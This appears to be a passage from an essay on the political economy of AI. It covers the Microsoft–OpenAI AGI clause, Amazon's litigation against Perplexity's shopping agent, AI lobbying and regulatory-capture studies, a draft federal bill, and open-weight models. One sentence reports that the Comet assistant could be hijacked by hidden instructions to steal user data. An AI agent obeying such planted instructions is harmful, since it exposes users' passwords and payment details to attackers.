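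Several Midwestern states gave family farmers some protection from large companies by restricting corporate farming. A federal appeals court struck down South Dakota's restrictions in 2003 and Nebraska's in 2006 under the Commerce Clause, which Upside and Wildtype now rely on. The precedent only partly helps those two companies, because the current bans distinguish between kinds of product rather than kinds of owner. The corporate farming restrictions also failed to stop industrial farms, which could expand in other states and sell their meat anywhere.

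Eighty years is still slow by the standards of an AI takeoff. *The future will be weirder than that* argues against planning as though AI would merely speed up familiar change, and predicts that AI will replace human judgment in every field. That would include the work of legislators and judges, so a ban that now seems secure might not survive, although no American state has yet repealed one.

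## AI developers, their investors and the writing of AI law

Ranchers can influence the sale of one product that AI might make cheaper, whereas AI developers and their investors decide what the models do and who can use them. Some of these investors also own older businesses that AI could damage. Microsoft sells office software and Amazon runs an online store, and each has committed billions of dollars to developers whose products could take its customers.

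### Microsoft and the AGI clause

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. In return, it got the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products and sell access to them through Azure, its cloud computing service. These rights covered only technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. This limit let the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI keep its most powerful systems from Microsoft.

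OpenAI had publicly defined AGI as AI that does most economically valuable mental tasks at least as well as a person. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration of AGI, which might have let OpenAI end or change the partnership. The clause also made the investment a poor hedge, because Microsoft would have had no right to use the kind of model that would most threaten its own software, one that could do most office work.

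The two companies removed that danger in October 2025 by agreeing that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, and that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. Microsoft then held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and OpenAI no longer had to offer Microsoft the first chance to supply its computing.

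They revised the agreement again in April 2026. The table compares the terms that OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026) published.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel confirms AGI | The same share until 2030, up to a cap, whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI |
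| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Access for software developers mostly on Azure alone until AGI | Any cloud service, with new products normally on Azure first |

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI and their process for confirming it still applied, according to Willison (2026). Two months later they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison, Directions on Microsoft (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* all interpreted this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. The change ended a conflict of interest, since OpenAI would have saved money by declaring AGI and Microsoft would have lost it.

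OpenAI said the new terms gave both companies flexibility and certainty. It also had reason to want them because Amazon, which competes with Microsoft's Azure, had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI, in turn, planned to use many of Amazon's own AI chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

Microsoft had far more influence over OpenAI than any oil company or Gulf fund has had over an AI developer. It owned over a quarter of OpenAI, supplied most of its computing and held an exclusive licence to its models. Microsoft still could not stop OpenAI from selling through a competitor, because OpenAI could get money and computing elsewhere.

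### What Microsoft's office software could lose

Microsoft sells Word, Excel and its other office programs mostly by subscription, and businesses pay for each employee who uses them. If AI lets a company do the same work with fewer people, the company needs fewer subscriptions. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for its user, could also write a report or build a budget itself, and the customer might never open Word or Excel.

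Suppose a company pays Microsoft $30 a month per employee for office software, or $30,000 for 1,000 employees. If AI lets 600 people do the work, the bill falls to $18,000. Microsoft could recover the lost $12,000 by charging $20 more for each remaining employee in return for AI features. It has done roughly this with Copilot, an assistant that works inside its office programs. Copilot is a case of steering because customers keep paying for Word so they can use the AI there.

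A start-up that sells only an agent has no subscriptions to lose, so if it charged the same company $5,000 a month, all of that would be a gain. Microsoft would lose money at that price if its own agent led the customer to cancel $12,000 of subscriptions. This is Arrow's replacement effect again. The non-exclusive licence makes it harder for Microsoft to hold back such an agent, because other software companies can now license the same OpenAI models. Microsoft therefore has to rely more on the files, email and habits that tie customers to its programs.

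Microsoft's 27 per cent stake in OpenAI covers part of the risk to its office business. If $100 of profit moved from that business to OpenAI, Microsoft would get back about $27 as a shareholder. It would get back less if new investors such as Amazon reduced its share, and nothing if the profit went to Google or to customers through lower prices.

### Amazon and the shopping agents

By July 2025 Amazon had changed its website's code to turn away Google's AI shopping agents, and it had taken similar steps against bots from Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon and Perplexity Clash Over Use of Third-Party AI Shopping Agents*. Amazon later planned to invest in OpenAI. If it does, and people start to shop through ChatGPT despite the blocking, Amazon will own part of the company that takes its customers.

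The dispute reached court over Comet, a web browser from Perplexity, a start-up best known for its AI search engine. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how Comet's assistant shops on Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of what the user sees to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. The user's browser carries these out, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity launched Comet anyway and declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them.

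In a letter to Perplexity that October, Amazon (2025) objected mainly on security grounds. Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect customers' passwords, payment details and shopping histories but disclaimed responsibility for keeping them safe. Security researchers had also found that attackers could hijack the assistant with hidden instructions and use it to steal data. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity called Amazon's threats "a bully tactic to scare disruptive companies" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

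Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI assistant in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store while the case went on. The judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the assistant, and a customer's permission did not change that, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

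A federal appeals court cancelled that order on 4 August. The law punishes "whoever" deliberately enters a computer without permission, and the judges held that this word means a person, while the assistant is only a tool. Because the user's browser contacted Amazon, the user, not the assistant, had entered the store. The judges also feared that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals just for using an AI browser.

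The ruling depends on how Perplexity built its product. In 2016 the same court held a company liable for causing messages to go out through Facebook's website, and a shopping agent that contacted Amazon from its developer's servers might also break the law. The judges added that Amazon could still enforce its terms of use as a contract. A contract claim can be enough to win. The data company hiQ Labs persuaded the appeals court that collecting public data from LinkedIn was not hacking, but it later lost on the contract claim and accepted a permanent ban and $500,000 in damages.

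Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for AI agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its lawsuit to rely more on contract law and to accuse Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that on 1 December the trial judge rejected part of the new version but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. If the assistant works differently on those devices, the appeals court's reasoning may not protect it there.

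Amazon has also blocked Muse, an AI assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon's store from the assistant. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

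The complaint about personalised pages is the one most closely related to the business Amazon could lose. Amazon sells some of the top positions on those pages to advertisers, and agents threaten this advertising income as they threaten Google's. An agent might also buy from another store.

The security risk is real too, but Amazon could deal with much of it by requiring agents to identify themselves and meet technical standards. The FCC reached a similar compromise in 1968, when it stopped AT&T from banning outside equipment but let it set standards for that equipment. American law has no such rule for online stores.

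Amazon controls less than AT&T did, because agents can shop elsewhere. Its block on agents works as long as shoppers care more about using Amazon than about using an agent. If that changed, smaller stores that allowed agents would take sales from Amazon, and Amazon would probably have to allow them too.

### Lobbying and election spending

AI developers have also tried to influence the law directly. The number of American lobbyists working on AI issues rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures cited in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists donations of $1 million each from Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple in support of Donald Trump. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, gave $250 million to groups that supported Trump before the 2024 election.

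In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg backed new election funds, which pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies favorable to the industry. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation, so the industry is funding opposing sides.

AI developers are the kind of small group that, according to Olson's theory, organises easily. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation is more likely to favour such a group when the technology changes quickly and the industry knows much more than its regulators. Olson's theory does not predict which laws developers will want, and they have not all wanted the same ones.

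In public, AI developers and their investors most often argue that regulation stifles innovation. They also complain of red tape and warn that their country will fall behind others, a warning gas producers also use to argue for gas-fired data centres. Some of this is reasonable, because a badly written rule can stop useful products, and regulators often know too little to write a good one without help from companies.

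European developers have lobbied too. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing-power threshold for its strictest rules. France's former digital minister, Cédric O, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French developer Mistral. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, after the European Commission took up the industry's call to simplify it. Governments also wanted investment and growth, so lobbying may not have been the deciding factor.

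### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates said it was weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web.

The critics objected that the organisations that evaluate AI models for dangers would not need a licence, so a developer might be able to choose an evaluator with little skill or independence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would find that hard to prove, since the developer usually knows far more about the model. A grave danger still a few years away might not count as imminent.

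A court process would also protect a developer from an official who wanted to block its model for political reasons. But the draft would put the burden of proof on the government, leaving every developer in AT&T's position in the Hush-A-Phone dispute, free to sell until somebody stopped it.

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. Companies often argue that different rules in each state are confusing and costly to follow, as the meatpackers did when they opposed state bans on cultivated meat. A single federal law can also be cheaper to influence than fifty state laws. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Trump had already signed an executive order against state AI laws.

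Companies regularly propose laws, and the draft might have been a starting point for bargaining, but it is still useful evidence of what a developer with a reputation for supporting regulation was willing to accept. Anthropic did not propose strict licensing requirements, which would have burdened smaller rivals more than itself.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord is not only about systems more capable than people.

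On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Reuters, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

Outside auditors could find problems that a company's own staff had missed or kept quiet about. But because the commitments are voluntary, the companies' main reason to honour them is to stay on good terms with the administration and the public. Developers can also cite the accord to argue that Congress does not need to pass a binding law.

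If Congress later made such audits compulsory, the cost could favour large developers. If an audit and a safety team cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it. A law could avoid this by exempting companies below a certain size.

### What studies of regulatory capture have measured

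Regulatory capture is the usual name for an industry's control over the rules meant to restrain it. In the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory, established companies seek strict rules to keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues use a wider definition that includes rules that are too weak. Under their definition, the policy must harm the public interest and result from industry influence.

Seventeen experts on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, were interviewed in January and February 2024. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, rather than the strict rules described in Stigler's theory. In 15 interviews, experts said companies influenced which issues policymakers took up. In 13 they mentioned direct advocacy, and in 10 they mentioned influence through academic research.

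Most of the experts did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They gave that view almost three years ago, before the 2025 executive orders, Anthropic's draft and the accord. The researchers also did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Before asking which channels mattered, the interviewer showed the experts a list of possible ones, which may have prompted some answers. Interviews like these can identify ways companies try to influence policy, but not how often they succeed.

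Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in news stories. They listed 27 ways companies or governments might bring it about, including lobbying, bribery, exaggerated claims and the use of weak jurisdictions. Two people then read each of 100 articles and marked every example they found. They agreed on 249 examples and found none in 11 articles.

These numbers depend heavily on which articles were chosen. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum because they dealt with capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods around international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

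| Finding | Forum articles (25) | Reuters articles (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of capture per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Share that mention lobbying | 40 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Share that mention officials moving to industry or the reverse | 24 per cent | 5 per cent |

Reuters probably reported little lobbying because most of it happens in private, so a low count in the news does not mean that lobbying is rare.

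The two readers also often disagreed at first. They chose exactly the same labels for 21 articles and had no label in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, but other readers might well have agreed on different labels.

Some of the labels also stretch the meaning of capture. Companies that ignored or misread existing laws, including copyright and privacy laws, were among the most common examples. A developer that copies books without permission may be breaking the law without changing it. Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure how much capture exists or whether any of these practices affected regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which goes further than their evidence.

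To measure capture, researchers would need to compare what governments did with what they would have done without the industry's influence. Cunningham and colleagues had such a comparison for drug projects, but AI law has few comparable cases so far. A researcher could start by following a single rule through its drafts. According to a study that Birhane and colleagues cite, the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, who worked with companies, weakened it at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional.

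### If a few AI companies controlled the economy

AI developers could eventually become more powerful than the industries they threaten. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes an extreme version of this outcome that would develop in four steps, and calls it a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be catastrophic.

- Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies a separate and more favourable set of laws.
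- The advantage helps AI companies buy businesses in other industries, such as energy and logistics, until they own much of the economy.
- Because AI matters to national security, the largest AI companies become partners of the state.
- They can then punish a country or a company by cutting off its access to AI.

In that world, an oil company or a retailer could not do much to block or steer AI, since an AI company could buy it or refuse to serve it. Small signs of the first two steps have appeared. The American government has promised data centres faster permits, and technology companies now finance their own power plants. But building a plant to run a data centre is still very far from owning the energy industry. Google refused to supply OpenAI with search results, which shows how a company can deny others an important input, although a court then ordered Google to share some of those results.

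Carvalho notes that this scenario depends on how easily and cheaply other companies can catch up with the leading models. The essay describes two other dangers that competition among developers would not prevent. If AI and robots can replace workers and soldiers, the wealthy would have less reason to pay for public schools or support democratic institutions. People might also stop learning skills that AI has already mastered and become less productive. Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool but also calls for changes to political institutions.

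Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, is concerned about slower progress. He argues that breakthroughs come from many people trying different things, and that a central planner or a dominant company tends to perfect methods it already knows. The Soviet Union succeeded in space but fell behind in computing. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones, but Japanese companies had put about two-thirds of their research into improving production, and they struggled when software became more important. American antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T, by contrast, opened markets to new companies.

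Countries differ in too many ways for these comparisons to prove much by themselves. The patent evidence from the Bell break-up is stronger, although Bell Labs invented the transistor while its owner was a monopoly.

Later events have weakened part of Frey's argument about AI. In 2025 Frey took language models' low scores on a reasoning test as a sign that larger models would not be enough for breakthroughs. The largest developers have since used AI to solve famous open problems in mathematics. This shows that a few very large companies can make breakthroughs while competing with one another. It does not prove that larger models alone were enough, because the newer models also use different training methods.

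Frey also warns that established companies lobby for rules, such as licensing requirements, that protect them from competition. Frey recommends protecting competition rather than particular companies.

### Rivals and downloadable models

Neither Carvalho's scenario nor Frey's describes the AI industry at the end of 2026 very well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have leading models, and Meta and xAI compete with them. Frey's example of concentration was the alliance of Microsoft and OpenAI, which had about 70 per cent of the commercial market for language models, according to the article. Within eight months, OpenAI could sell through Microsoft's competitors.

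Open-weight models make concentration even harder. Their developers publish the numbers that a model learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public models that users cannot download. He estimated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

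Such a short lag limits any developer's power to raise prices or refuse customers. If OpenAI raised its prices sharply or cut off a customer, the customer could switch to another developer or run an open-weight model almost as good as OpenAI's. An incumbent that wanted to hold back AI would have to pay every developer, like the firm with ten rivals in the buyout example.

The lag may understate the leaders' advantage. Benchmarks can overstate the ability of a model tuned for them, and the comparison covers only public models. Developers also use stronger models internally, and Microsoft's 2025 agreement with OpenAI treated such models separately from the ones on sale.

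A three-month lead would also matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development. If progress became ten times as fast, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. Followers would speed up too, but they would have weaker AI and probably less computing power. That would make Carvalho's scenario more plausible, because it depends on nobody catching up.

Developers are easier to replace than most of the companies they threaten. A company that uses an AI model over the internet can often switch to another within days, whereas a company that wants to stop using oil has to change its vehicles. A rival can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms of use. Developers must keep spending heavily on new models because old ones lose their value quickly.

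Computing power is much harder to replace. Open-weight models still need chips and data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent these out whichever model a customer uses. Microsoft could lose its advantage in models and still earn money from customers who run a competitor's model on Azure. If power over AI becomes concentrated, the owners of data centres and chip designs may hold it, rather than model developers.

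Because developers are easy to displace, they have a strong reason to seek legal protection, as the ranchers did. A law against open-weight models would be the most valuable protection. Developers could defend it on safety grounds with some force, since nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after people have downloaded it. The law could not remove existing copies or bind developers in China, but it could stop large American companies from using the models openly, and those companies are among the customers American developers most want to keep.
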